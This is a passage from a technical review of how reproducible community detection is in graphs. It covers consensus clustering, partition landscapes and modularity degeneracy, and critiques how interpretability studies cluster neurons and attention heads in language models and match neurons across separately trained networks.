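Some researchers have hoped that consensus clustering would also show when a graph has no modules. A random graph has many high-scoring partitions with little in common, so combining them should leave no modules. Campigotto, Guillaume and Seifi (2013) make this claim in the subtitle of *The power of consensus: Random graphs have no communities*.

Peixoto (2021), in *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection in networks*, gives a counterexample to the idea that consensus clustering prevents overfitting. He combined 100,000 partitions of a small random graph, each obtained by maximising modularity. The partitions varied considerably but also agreed substantially, and nothing in the consensus indicated that the graph was random. They agreed because every run searched the same graph and could find the same accidental clusters. Peixoto concludes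 that disagreement between partitions and overfitting are separate problems, so reducing one doesn't fix the other.

The best reply comes from Jeub and colleagues, whose method found no communities in graphs with μ of 0.8 or more, where the built-in communities were too faint to detect. On the same graphs, the individual runs and the original consensus procedure both returned clusters essentially unrelated to the built-in communities. Being able to return nothing is a real improvement, but the method only tests whether the partitions agree more than shuffled partitions would. The runs on those 1,000-node graphs evidently disagreed enough that the test found no significant agreement. On Peixoto's small graph the runs did agree, so the test would probably have found their agreement significant.

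A result from Bassett and colleagues seems to favour consensus, but it comes from combining partitions of 100 different networks rather than repeated partitions of one. In each network, they randomly scrambled the links that connect each brain region to itself from one time window to the next. Each network had its own accidental patterns, so the partitions had nothing to agree on, and the consensus left all 112 regions in clusters of their own. When a researcher runs Louvain 100 times on one neuron graph, the same accidental patterns are present in every run, as in Peixoto's case.

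A natural check is to apply the whole procedure separately to each of several shuffled copies of the graph and compare how much the runs agree there with how much they agree on the real graph. If they agree just as much on the shuffled copies, their agreement on the real graph is no evidence of modules. If they agree more on the real graph, it differs from a random one, but some of its clusters may still be spurious. Peixoto shows this second problem using Q instead of agreement. He added a clique of six nodes to a random graph, and the highest Q became significantly larger than in random graphs (P = 0.002). The best partition roughly recovered the clique but also contained seven spurious communities.

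He does endorse one kind of consensus. If a researcher has a statistical model of how the graph arose and weights each partition by its probability under that model, the consensus of all the partitions is the best estimate of the true one, under a suitable error measure. It can be more accurate than the single most probable partition. Repeated Louvain runs instead weight each partition by how often the search reaches it, and Louvain reaches a narrower range of partitions than simulated annealing does. A co-assignment of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that two neurons have a 90% probability of belonging together.

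Consensus partitions can also agree closely with one another when they are wrong. Tandon and colleagues compared consensus partitions on benchmark graphs as the communities became harder to find. The input Louvain partitions gradually lost all resemblance to each other, but the consensus partitions kept an average NMI close to 1, even where they no longer detected the communities. In that range, the disagreement among the Louvain runs was a useful warning, which was lost when they were combined. A paper that reports a stable consensus should therefore also report how closely the input partitions agreed.

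### Stability and the shape of the objective

A theoretical result explains why even perfect stability is weak evidence that clusters are correct. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) study algorithms that divide data points into clusters by minimising a cost. They imagine drawing two samples from the same source, clustering each, and measuring the share of pairs of points on which the two results disagree. An algorithm is stable if this share approaches zero as the samples grow.

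A clustering algorithm is provably stable if exactly one clustering minimizes its cost on the full data distribution and the cost of its results approaches that minimum as the samples grow. It is provably unstable if a symmetry of the distribution turns each best clustering into a different one. Neither proof depends on whether the clusters correspond to real groups.

Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no groups, yet K-means is stable on them for any number of clusters k, because it has exactly one best solution, which cuts the interval into k equal pieces. Now suppose the points are spread evenly over two separate intervals of equal length, and K-means is run with three clusters. The best solution splits one of the intervals, but splitting either is equally good, so the result is unstable. If slightly more of the data is moved to the right-hand interval, splitting that one becomes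 the only best solution. K-means is then stable with three clusters, although there are still only two groups.

The paper left open whether several equally good solutions always cause instability. Simon's lecture slides, *Stability of Clustering* (2007), cite a later proof that they do for K-means. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found that clusters are also stable when few points lie near the boundaries between them, but the reverse isn't always true.

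These theorems concern new samples of data and don't cover modularity or search seeds, but the reasoning applies here to some extent. Because exact ties are rare in weighted graphs, a neuron graph built from correlations almost always has a single partition with the highest Q. With enough data, a perfect search should recover that partition every time, even if the network has no modules.

Ben-David and colleagues also describe the practical case, in which both the data and the search are limited. If the sample determines the objective only to within some margin, the algorithm in effect picks at random from all the clusterings within that margin of the best. Instability then depends on how many different near-optimal partitions there are and how large the errors are. More data and longer searches reduce instability without making the partition with the highest Q any more meaningful.

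If the edge between cliques 1 and 2 in the ring is even very slightly heavier than the other edges between cliques, the first tiling becomes the only optimum. An exact solver would then return that tiling on every run, with all 24 cliques wrongly merged in pairs. Every entry of the co-assignment matrix would be 0 or 1, so no threshold could separate the merged cliques.

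## When the partitions fall into several groups

Suppose half of the runs on the ring of 24 cliques return the first tiling and half return the second. Consensus clustering then gives either 24 single cliques or six groups of four, depending on its threshold, and no run returned either of these partitions. Peixoto likens such a consensus to the mean of a distribution with two peaks, which describes neither peak. Betzel notes that the procedure assumes a single representative set of communities. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues mention picking the partition most similar, on average, to the others, but here that would return one tiling and leave out the other.

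### Mapping the distances

One can detect such groups by making a table of the distances between every pair of partitions and sorting it so that similar partitions are next to each other. With the two tilings, the sorted table has two blocks of zeros.

Calatayud, Bernardo-Madrid and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the solution landscape enables more reliable network community detection*, use a distance that is easy to interpret. For each cluster C_i of partition P, they find the most similar cluster C′_j of partition P′ and average the mismatch over the N nodes:

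d(P, P′) = Σ_i (|C_i|/N) × min_j (1 − |C_i ∩ C′_j| / |C_i ∪ C′_j|)

They then average this with the distance from P′ to P. In the ring, a cluster of one tiling shares five nodes with its best match, out of 15 in either, so the distance is 0.67. (The figures for the ring here are again direct calculations.)

The grouping procedure sorts the partitions by quality and makes the best one the centre of the first group. Each later partition joins the group of the first centre less than a threshold distance d_max away, or starts a new group if no centre is that close. A d_max of 0.2 separates the tilings, while a d_max of 0.7 groups them together, so the number of groups depends partly on the researcher's choice of d_max.

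The distances mean more when read alongside Q. Holmgren, Bernenko and Lizana (2022), in *Mapping robust multiscale communities in chromosome contact networks*, distinguish four cases:

| Spread in distance | Spread in Q | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The runs found nearly the same partition |
| High | High | The runs found different partitions, some better than others |
| High | Low | The graph is degenerate, and Q gives no reason to prefer one partition |
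| Low | High | Unsound, since similar partitions shouldn't differ much in Q |

The mean distance between group centres is a better measure of spread here than the variance of those distances. With only two groups there is a single distance, so the variance is zero no matter how far apart they are. Holmgren and colleagues use the mean when they compare settings. They also claim that finding similar partitions guarantees that the search reached the highest Q. This is too strong, because every run could stop at the same local maximum.

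Their graph is a useful comparison for neurons because it is almost fully connected, with mostly weak edges. Its nodes are segments of human chromosome 10, and each edge's weight is how often two segments touch. They ran a version of Louvain 1,000 times at each setting, with a chance term that expects fewer contacts between segments further apart on the chromosome. For small communities, one version of this term gave partitions with nearly identical Q, but many differed so much from the rest that they formed their own groups. When they made the expected contacts fall more slowly with distance, most runs found the same partition. Degeneracy can therefore depend on the chance term, which is worrying for neuron graphs because the usual chance term is already doubtful there.

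Agreement can also be trivial. The most stable setting for large communities put most of the chromosome in one giant cluster.

### How many runs are enough

Calatayud and colleagues hold out 100 partitions, group the rest, and compute the share of held-out partitions that fall within d_max of a group's centre. They suggest one can stop when this share exceeds, say, 0.9.

They tried this on a graph linking 4,999 mammal species to the areas where they live, using InfoMap rather than modularity. With d_max = 0.2, 200 runs were enough. All 1,500 runs fell into two groups, of 970 and 530, whose best partitions were almost equal in quality. With d_max = 0.025, the share passed 0.9 only after about 900 runs, which formed 188 groups.

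A second method fitted a stochastic block model, in which the chance of an edge between two nodes depends on the groups they belong to. No two of its 1,500 partitions were within 0.2 of each other. *Beyond One Solution* (2024) reports a similar contrast on a network of research collaborations. InfoMap found four solutions, one with a probability of about 0.85, while Louvain found 46, none with a probability above 0.25. A stopping rule therefore applies only to the algorithm that produced the partitions.

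Even with a share of 0.9, there may be rare kinds of partition that have not appeared in any run. A kind that appears in 1% of runs has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 runs. Neural network studies commonly use ten runs, and a kind that appears in one run out of five has an 11% chance of not appearing in any of them.

### Modes with weights

Peixoto divides the collection into modes, each a set of partitions that vary around a common division. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the method first has to renumber the partitions to fit one another. For each partition, let n_i(s) be the number of other partitions in which node i has label s. Giving cluster r the label s then earns

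w_rs = Σ ln[n_i(s) + 1]

summed over the nodes in cluster r. The program pairs clusters with labels so that the total is as large as possible. This is a standard matching problem, and a known algorithm solves it in time that grows as the cube of the number of clusters . The program repeats this for every partition until no label changes, and can then estimate each node's probability of being in each cluster.

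One set of probabilities isn't enough to describe the two tilings. One of the best renumberings keeps one clique of each pair in place, so half of the nodes seem perfectly stable and the other half evenly split. An equally good renumbering swaps which half seems stable and which seems split.

Peixoto therefore gives each mode its own probabilities, and a weight equal to its share of the partitions. The program moves partitions between modes, and merges or splits modes, whenever this makes the whole arrangement more probable. Nobody has to set the number of modes in advance. For a mode with M partitions and B labels, each node contributes the factor

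(B − 1)! × Π_r n_i(r)! / (M + B − 1)!

where n_i(r) now counts the partitions in the mode that give node i the label r. An extra mode fits the partitions more closely but adds a new set of probabilities for every node, which only pays off if there are enough partitions to estimate them. With five copies of each tiling, the formula favours a single mode, even though the copies are identical. Two modes win from about 36 runs. Peixoto advises using enough partitions that adding more no longer changes the modes, and his own examples use 100,000.

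In a network of books on American politics, for example, two books are linked if the same people bought them. Partitions sampled from a block model of this network fell into 11 modes, and the largest contained only about 23% of the partitions. The most probable partition belonged to the third-largest mode. A consensus partition that assigned each book to its most common cluster combined pieces of different modes and was very improbable.

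In that example, a mode's weight measures how plausible it is under the block model. If the partitions come from Louvain, the weight is only the share of runs that ended in that mode. Finding a single mode also doesn't prove that the division is right. On a network of American football games, a simple block model gave a single mode while a more flexible model gave seven, and Peixoto warns that the simple model may have missed real structure.

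### A few representative partitions

Kirkley and Newman (2021), in *Representative community divisions of networks*, look for a few partitions that can stand for the rest. They imagine sending the whole collection to somebody in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the representatives in full, then describes each other partition by how it differs from its representative. With N nodes, S partitions and K representatives, the average length per partition is

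L = (N/S) Σ_k H(R_k) + H(c) + (N/S) Σ_k Σ_p H(P_p | R_k) + λK

The first term is the information needed to describe the representatives R_k, and H(c) is the information needed to specify which representative each partition belongs to. The third term is the information needed to describe how each partition differs from its representative, including the contingency table between the two. The last term is a penalty that stops the number of representatives from growing as more runs are added. Kirkley and Newman set λ = 1, but say that there is normally no single correct number of representatives.

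For five copies of each tiling, the description length is 104 bits with one representative and 89 with two, excluding the contingency tables, which add the same amount to both. Two representatives give the shorter description from eight runs onwards. Peixoto's model needs far more runs because it describes each group with a table of probabilities instead of a single partition. With thousands of partitions, Peixoto's model finds more groups. It found 11 modes for the political books, where Kirkley and Newman found two representatives. They think their method penalises small variations more heavily. Kirkley and Newman's method is more practical for a study with ten or twenty runs of Louvain.

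Their tests also used a block model, and the results don't all carry over to modularity (Q). In a ring of eight cliques of six nodes, they found two representatives of about equal weight, one for each way of pairing adjacent cliques. Modularity doesn't produce this ambiguity, because eight separate cliques score 0.81 and four pairs only 0.72.

Each representative is a partition that some run returned, so one can look up its Q. But it can't correct errors that all the runs share, or errors that vary between runs, which a consensus can correct. When Hussain and colleagues tested the method on graphs with known communities, its accuracy closely followed that of the input partitions if the partitions were similar. If they were very different, the method chose from the best of them.

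### Building blocks

The two tilings have no cluster in common, but both keep every clique whole. Riolo and Newman (2019) argue in *Consistency of community structure in complex networks* that this is typical. In their view, high-scoring partitions are mostly different combinations of the same building blocks, which are groups of nodes that nearly always stay together.

The simplest way to find the blocks is to group nodes that share a cluster in every partition, but then a single stray assignment splits a block. Riolo and Newman score blocks by how much information they give about the partitions, minus the information needed to specify the contingency table. This score is zero if all the nodes form one block or if every node is its own block. Their program starts with single nodes, repeatedly merges the two blocks that raise the average score most (or lower it least), and keeps the stage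 with the highest score.

On a ring of 20 cliques, the best partition from their block model had only five groups, but the building blocks were exactly the 20 cliques. In the social network of characters from *Les Misérables*, they found eight building blocks. Combining these blocks reproduced each of four high-scoring partitions, with at most seven characters misplaced.

If neuron graphs behave like this, the blocks could be reproducible even when the reported clusters are not. However, the method can also return blocks from unrelated partitions. When Peixoto applied a consensus method based on the same score to random divisions of 100 nodes into four groups, it returned more groups as he added partitions. The size of the blocks is therefore better evidence than their existence. In unrelated partitions of 120 nodes into twelve equal clusters, about three pairs of nodes would stay together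 through three runs, and probably none through four. In contrast, the 240 pairs within cliques stay together however many tilings one adds. Runs on the same graph are related, though, so one should also compare the blocks with those from shuffled copies of the graph.

Peixoto also asks why the search didn't return the blocks as communities if they are real. He suspects that the model was too biased toward few groups, and reports that a better one recovers the correct groups directly in Riolo and Newman's artificial examples. For modularity, the resolution limit is an obvious reason for the same failure. But blocks don't always exist. When Peixoto applied the better model to the political books network, the modes grouped the individual nodes differently rather than combining the same blocks in new ways.

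### Sampling in proportion to an exponential of Q

Zhang and Moore use the same temperature-based weighting as Massen and Doye, exp(Q/T), and look for what the probable partitions have in common. They do this without starting from a collection of runs. A group of nodes counts as a community only if many high-scoring partitions share it.

In the ring at T = 0.001, a partition with six pairs and twelve single cliques is only 15% as probable as a tiling. But there are 24,752 such partitions and only two tilings, so together they are about 1,900 times as probable as the tilings. All 24,752 keep the cliques whole, though any two neighbouring cliques are paired in just a quarter of them. The two tilings dominate only at much lower temperatures. At T = 0.00005, they have about 88% of the total probability. Riolo and Newman object that weighting partitions by an exponential of Q has no formal justification,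 and they prefer the probabilities that a block model provides.

Zhang and Moore use message passing instead of drawing samples. The program repeatedly updates each node's cluster probabilities from those of its neighbours until the probabilities converge, then puts each node in its most probable cluster. This treats the information from different neighbours as nearly independent, which is a poor approximation when the neighbours are also linked to each other, as they often are in correlation graphs of neurons.

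Aref and colleagues included this method in their exact-optimisation study under the name "Belief". It found no optimal partitions, but that isn't a criticism, since it doesn't try to maximise modularity and Aref and colleagues don't claim that maximum-modularity partitions are the best ones. However, its partition had a negative Q on 45 of the 80 graphs.

The negative scores are harder to excuse, because putting every node in one cluster would have scored zero. The program may have found no agreement among high-scoring partitions, which would make each node's probabilities nearly equal. Choosing the largest would then give an almost random partition, which on average scores slightly below zero. Finding no agreement would be the right result for a random graph if the program reported it as "no communities". But only 20 of the 80 graphs were random, so at least 25 of the negative scores came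 from real networks. Some of those networks may have no communities that high-scoring partitions agree on, or the software may have worked badly on small graphs. Aref and colleagues counted every negative score as zero when they measured how close each method came to the maximum, so their comparison doesn't distinguish a score just below zero from a much worse one. A fairer test would use graphs with and without planted communities, and check whether the method finds the planted ones and reports none when there are none.

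## Re-clustering the same trained network

Re-clustering a trained network takes very little computation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* maps the connections of GPT-2 in 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and a Louvain search of a 133-node graph is almost instant. A researcher can therefore repeat the search, redraw the graph, or change what counts as an edge before training a second network. If the clusters aren't stable across these tests, a comparison with another network's clusters will be hard to interpret.

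### Ten searches of one graph

That paper draws its edges from the network's weights alone. For each pair of attention heads in different layers, it measures how well the directions the earlier head writes to line up with those the later head reads from. Each pair gets three scores, because the later head uses what it reads to decide what to look for, which positions match, and what to copy. Of the 28,512 scores, the paper keeps 1,051 that are unusually high for heads that far apart, using a procedure meant to limit false positives to 5% of those kept. An edge's weight is the number of scores kept for its two heads, from one to three.

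The resulting graph connects 133 of the 144 heads. With γ = 1 and the first seed, Louvain divides them into clusters of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with Q = 0.283. Over ten seeds, Q ranges from 0.264 to 0.285. Nine of the partitions have five clusters and one has six. The other nine partitions have an average ARI of 0.84 with the first, and the lowest is 0.67.

The paper calls this stable, which is roughly right for the average but too strong for the minimum. Calculating directly from the published cluster sizes, moving eight heads from the largest cluster to the second largest gives an ARI of 0.83, and moving 22 gives 0.67. But merging the two smallest clusters gives 0.87 without breaking up either of them. A typical run may therefore have reassigned a few heads, or merged or split a cluster, and the average ARI doesn't distinguish the two. The paper also compares only nine of the 45 pairs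 of runs, and two runs that each resemble the first can resemble each other less.

The lowest Q is 7% below the highest, far more than the 1% that Rubinov and Sporns allowed for a near-optimal partition. By their standard, the run that scored 0.264 stopped at a poor local maximum. The paper reports the ranges of Q and ARI without matching them run by run, so the ARI of 0.67 may or may not come from that run. If it does, a researcher can discard the run, and the remaining partitions will look more alike. If it comes from a run that scored 0.285, GPT-2's heads can be divided in at least two quite different ways that are about equally good.

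The evidence is better for a few particular heads. Two of the three known "name-mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence, join the five induction heads in every run, and the third never does. Five heads picked at random would all land in one cluster of the first partition about once in 440 tries. But the induction cluster of the first partition also has 23 other heads. The co-assignment matrix would show how many of them stay with the induction heads from run to run, which an ARI for the whole graph can't.

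### Keeping the best run, combining runs, or reporting one

*No Clustering, No Routing* tests whether the neurons that matter most for rare words form modules in the last layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. It keeps the partition with the highest Q from 100 runs. The Q values lie between 0.03 and 0.11, about the same as for random groups of neurons of the same size, so the paper concludes that these neurons are not modular.

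Keeping the best run is right for that conclusion, because the claim concerns only the height of Q, which a poor search would understate. The random groups need equally thorough searches, but giving them fewer runs would have made the rare-word neurons look more modular by comparison, and they did not look more modular. An exact method could also replace the 100 runs, because the paper reports only about 15 to 20 of these neurons, and a graph of 20 nodes has at most 190 edges, which is easy to solve exactly.

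If Q had been high and the paper had also reported which neurons belonged together, keeping the best run would have been much weaker evidence, because Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that the best of many runs was usually less reproducible than a consensus.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) use consensus in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. Their nodes are whole weight matrices rather than neurons, with seven in each layer of Llama 2 and two related models. To draw the edges, they pruned each model separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They also had GPT-3.5 list which of 53 cognitive skills each question required. Two matrices have a heavy edge between them if they matter for the same skills.

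According to their supplement, Bhandari and colleagues ran Louvain 100 times on the same graph, built the co-assignment matrix, and clustered it with Ward's method, which starts from single nodes and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. Ward's method produces a full tree of clusters from any matrix, even one built from runs that hardly agree, so the clusters alone don't show how much the runs agreed. The paper's ARI values don't show this either, because they compare clusters of skills with categories from psychology rather than comparing the runs with each other.

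A figure caption describes a different procedure, with runs at several resolutions and another method for merging the groups. The difference matters because low agreement between runs at the same γ suggests degeneracy, but at different γ it may only mean that the clusters differ in size.

Their graph is also partly random, because they thin out its dense connections with a random procedure before clustering. They note that the result varies each time. They can't show the effect of this step by searching the same thinned graph 100 times. Thinning the graph 100 times and searching each version once would have taken little more work, and the consensus would then have covered the randomness in both the thinning and the search.

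Bhandari and colleagues find that the clusters have significantly different skill profiles, but this is weak evidence that the clusters are meaningful, because they built the edges from those same profiles. In a more independent test, they retrained only the matrices in one cluster on questions that matched its skills, and accuracy was no better than when they retrained a random set of the same size. However, they made the "random" set by replacing each matrix in the cluster with one of the same type a layer or two away, so the result may show that neighbouring layers are interchangeable rather than that the clusters are meaningless.

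When *The Communication Map of a Transformer* repeats its analysis on other models, it uses only the first seed's partition for each model and picks out the cluster where the induction heads are concentrated. That cluster contains all five of the model's strongest induction heads in GPT-2 medium but only three in Pythia-160m. One seed isn't enough to tell whether the other two belong elsewhere or Louvain happened to put them there. In Pythia-2.8B, the cluster contains four of the five, but also 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. A random set that large would include at least four of the five about 11% of the time, even without choosing the most favourable cluster.

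### Redrawing the graph

The ten searches of GPT-2's heads also used the same rule for selecting edges. The rule keeps scores that are unusually high relative to an estimate of their normal spread. The paper's main estimate keeps 1,051 scores, and a second, equally reasonable one keeps 987, of which 986 are among the 1,051. An ordinary standard deviation, which the highest scores inflate, would remove 61% of the edges. Clustering the version with 987 scores would be a mild test of stability. Deleting a random 5% of the edges before each search would be a harder test, and would match the share of false positives that the paper accepts.

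The interpretability company Goodfire worked at a much larger scale in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. It gave Llama-3.1-8B ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen to elicit particular behaviours. It scored each neuron at the last position of each prompt by multiplying the neuron's activity by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

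Two neurons have an edge if they appear together in these lists for at least five prompts and the z-score of that count, relative to what their separate frequencies predict, is at least 8. This z-score is the edge's weight. The researchers ran Leiden with the Constant Potts Model as its objective, at six values of γ from 32 to 1,024. When γ is 256, for example, two groups stay in one cluster only if the average z-score between their members is above 256, counting missing edges as zero. The researchers discarded clusters of more than 128 neurons and pooled the rest.

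To find out whether the clusters do anything, they set neurons to zero on about nine million new prompts and measured how much the probabilities for the next word changed. They used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. A cluster explains a prediction within a set of layers if it passes three tests:

1. Switching off the cluster in those layers changes the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
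2. Switching off all the other neurons in those layers, apart from the "always on" ones, leaves the prediction nearly intact, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
3. Switching off both the cluster and the others, again apart from the "always on" neurons, gives a divergence of at least 0.7. Without this condition, any cluster would pass the second test in layers that don't matter for the prompt.

A prompt counts as covered if any cluster passes all three tests in at least one layer. Coverage depends heavily on γ:

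| Values of γ | New prompts covered |
|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128, 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256, 512 | 9.03% |
| 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.28% |
| All 14 values tried, from 0.25 to 2,048 | 10.37% |

The best single value is 256, but the best pair is 128 and 512. Neither covers more than 5.74% of prompts alone, so at most 3.35% can be covered at both. The clusters found in the two searches therefore explain largely different predictions. The size limit may account for some of this difference, because it removes large clusters, which are more common when γ is low.

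The researchers say that the clusters are sensitive to both γ and the data used to build the graph, but they report no agreement score for changes in the data. Total coverage seems less sensitive. In a separate experiment with one million prompts, the clusters covered 9.94% of a smaller test set, almost as much as with ten million. Coverage, like Q, can stay the same while neurons change clusters, so the smaller graph may have produced the same clusters or different ones that cover about as many prompts.

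Coverage was also nearly identical on the prompts used to build the graph (10.21%) and on the new ones (10.28%), which is good evidence that the clusters keep working on new text. The researchers held the clusters fixed and changed only the test prompts, so this result doesn't show whether new text would produce the same clusters.

A direct check would split the ten million prompts in half, build a graph from each half, and compare the clusters. It would also need to run Leiden with several seeds on each graph to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the search. The comparisons in the paper's appendices vary γ and the method of scoring neurons, but not the search seed.

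### What switching neurons off can settle

An agreement score can be perfect even when the clusters have no effect on the model's output, so causal tests are needed to measure that effect. One of Goodfire's clusters includes six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts that end in "an", switching off these six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four "always on" neurons, while switching off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave only 0.053.

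The tests are much less informative about exactly which neurons belong to the cluster. The researchers took 100 of these prompts, kept the other neurons in the six layers switched off, and tried every subset of the six:

| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and its best partner | 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron alone | 0.68 |
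| The four others, without that pair | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

So two neurons are enough to pass the second test. They might narrowly fail the first, since removing them gives a divergence of 0.65 and the threshold is 0.7. But removing one more raises the divergence to 2.20, so a cluster of those three would probably pass all the tests. If two searches put different subsets of these neurons in the cluster, both clusters could pass the causal tests even if the ARI between the two partitions was low.

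The tests don't exclude irrelevant neurons either. If a neuron has no effect, adding it to a cluster changes none of the three results, as long as the cluster stays within the limit of 128. A cluster may also depend on a single member. In one cluster that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron clearly belongs, but the result is little evidence of whether the others do.

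Goodfire's random baseline shows that clusters can pass the tests with the wrong neurons in them. The researchers took the clusters from the experiment with one million prompts and shuffled neurons between them within each layer, so that every cluster kept its size and its layers. The shuffled clusters still covered 2.91% of prompts, against 9.94% for the originals. This may be partly because some neurons are strong enough to make a cluster pass on their own. A cluster also has many chances to pass, because the researchers try every run of consecutive layers in its list, or 21 runs for a cluster in six layers. The originals covered more than three times as many prompts, so the grouping matters, but passing on a few prompts is weak evidence for any particular cluster.

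The ablation in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* leaves a similar gap. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in the induction cluster with their averages removed 94.7% of GPT-2's ability to continue a repeated sequence. Doing the same to only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and doing it to random sets of 30 heads in the same layers typically removed 1.9%. So at least some of the other 25 heads in the cluster also contribute.

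One of those 25 is a known part of the induction mechanism, a head that attends to the previous word. Removing only the other 24 destroyed 13.5%, while removing one of five random sets of the same size destroyed 36.1%. The 24 matter mainly in combination with the rest, and the experiment doesn't show which of them are needed. It also used only the first seed's cluster. Repeating it with the clusters from the other nine seeds would show whether the heads that change clusters affect the model's behaviour.

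### Changing what counts as similar

Redefining similarity between neurons may change the clusters most. Lange and colleagues found little agreement between clusters from input-based measures and clusters from output-based measures. They compared the partitions with element-centric similarity and report that other scores gave similar results. Element-centric similarity isn't corrected for chance, so partitions that agree little can still score well above zero. For example, two unrelated partitions of a 64-neuron layer into four equal clusters would score about 0.29.

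They also clustered 500 untrained networks. The output-based measures agreed with each other about as well before training as after it, probably because they all depend on the same outgoing weights, which exist before training. Agreement between two output-based measures is therefore not evidence that training produced the clusters. The input-based measures agreed with each other only after training. The gap between the two families already existed in untrained networks, and training narrowed it slightly.

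Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised Q more than any other setting they tried, although the number of clusters hardly changed. They conclude that dropout turns groups of neurons into near-copies of one another. Such groups should be stable across search seeds, but they would be backups for one another, which isn't what most researchers mean by a module.

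These results come from small networks. Goodfire's experiment with one million prompts provides indirect evidence from a large language model. It repeated the whole procedure with eight ways of scoring neurons. Five of the scores used gradients to estimate a neuron's effect on the output, and the resulting clusters covered 6.3% to 9.9% of prompts. Clusters from the three scores that used only activity covered 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled clusters.

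This fits the small-network result, since neurons that were highly active together were mostly not the ones that produced a prediction together. The comparison favoured the gradient scores, because they estimate effects on the output, which the causal tests measure. A test of which inputs the clusters respond to might have given a different ranking. The scores also determined which neurons entered the graph, so the clusterings differed in which neurons they included as well as in how they grouped them. Repeating Lange and colleagues' comparison properly would require clustering a single set of neurons in the language model twice, once by shared activity and once by shared effect, and measuring the agreement between the two partitions.

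## Comparing clusters between separately trained networks

Re-clustering a trained network doesn't change its neuron numbers, but those numbers don't correspond to the ones in a separately trained network. Because the two networks share no neurons, a researcher has to decide what counts as "the same" cluster before asking whether the same clusters reappeared.

### Why neuron numbers carry no meaning

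Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Take a layer that computes h = σ(Wx + b) from its input x, followed by a layer that computes Vh. The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ gives

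VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀPσ(Wx + b) = Vσ(Wx + b)

so the output is the same for every input. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3,498 such reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 neurons. Only the random seed determines which of them training arrives at.

Suppose a layer has six neurons in two clusters, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Swapping neurons 3 and 4, with all their weights, leaves the network's function and its graph's Q unchanged, but the clusters become {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. Comparing the neurons by number gives an ARI of −0.11 between the two partitions. Of the 720 ways to number the six neurons, 648 give −0.11 and the other 72 give 1, so the average is exactly 0. In a large layer, nearly every renumbering gives an ARI close to 0.

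Unlike neurons, the weight matrices that Bhandari and colleagues cluster have fixed roles in the architecture, so one can compare them by position across models of the same design. Attention heads within a layer of GPT-2, however, are as interchangeable as neurons.

### Comparing only scores and cluster counts

The easiest way to avoid this problem is to cluster each network separately and compare quantities that don't depend on how neurons are numbered: the modularity Q, the number of clusters and their sizes. This needs no shared data and works even for networks of different widths. But very different partitions can score the same, so this comparison can only support claims about how modular the networks are.

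It isn't completely safe even for that, because networks have symmetries besides reordering, such as rescaling, as Ainsworth and colleagues point out. If σ is the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But this changes every edge at that neuron in a graph of connection weights, and may change Q too. It doesn't affect a correlation graph, because correlations don't depend on scale.

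If researchers impose groups before training, they can compare each network's clusters with those groups instead of with another network's clusters. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) does this for recurrent networks with two predefined groups of neurons. The NMI between the groups and the detected communities was 0.926 ± 0.224 when training minimised mutual information, and 0.018 when it did not. With two groups, chance adds little to NMI, so the contrast is convincing. The wide spread probably means that most networks matched almost perfectly and a few failed. This comparison doesn't help with modules that nobody specified in advance.

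### Matching neurons one to one

Computing an ARI between two networks requires pairing their neurons. Matching by activity runs the same inputs through both networks and calculates the correlation between each neuron in network A and every neuron in the same layer of network B. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

Taking the best pair first can go wrong. Suppose these are the correlations between two neurons in each network:

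| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing a1 with b1 because 0.9 is the highest value leaves a2 with b2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, for a total of 1.6. One then gives each neuron in B the number of its partner in A and calculates ARI as if both partitions came from the same network.

Researchers can replace the raw correlations with other measures of similarity. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives each neuron a signature based on the inputs that activate it, builds a matrix of the mismatch between each pair of neurons, and finds the assignment that minimizes the total mismatch.

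Matching by weights needs no data. Two neurons in the first hidden layer are probably counterparts if their incoming weights are nearly equal. In later layers, this comparison depends on the matching of the previous layer, so the layers can't be matched separately. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best matching for all layers at once is NP-hard if the network has more than two layers of weights. Their algorithm instead finds the best matching for one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeats this across layers until nothing changes. It usually takes seconds to minutes, but it processes the layers in random order and can stop at a matching that isn't the best overall. The result can therefore depend on the algorithm's own random seed as well as the seeds used to train the networks.

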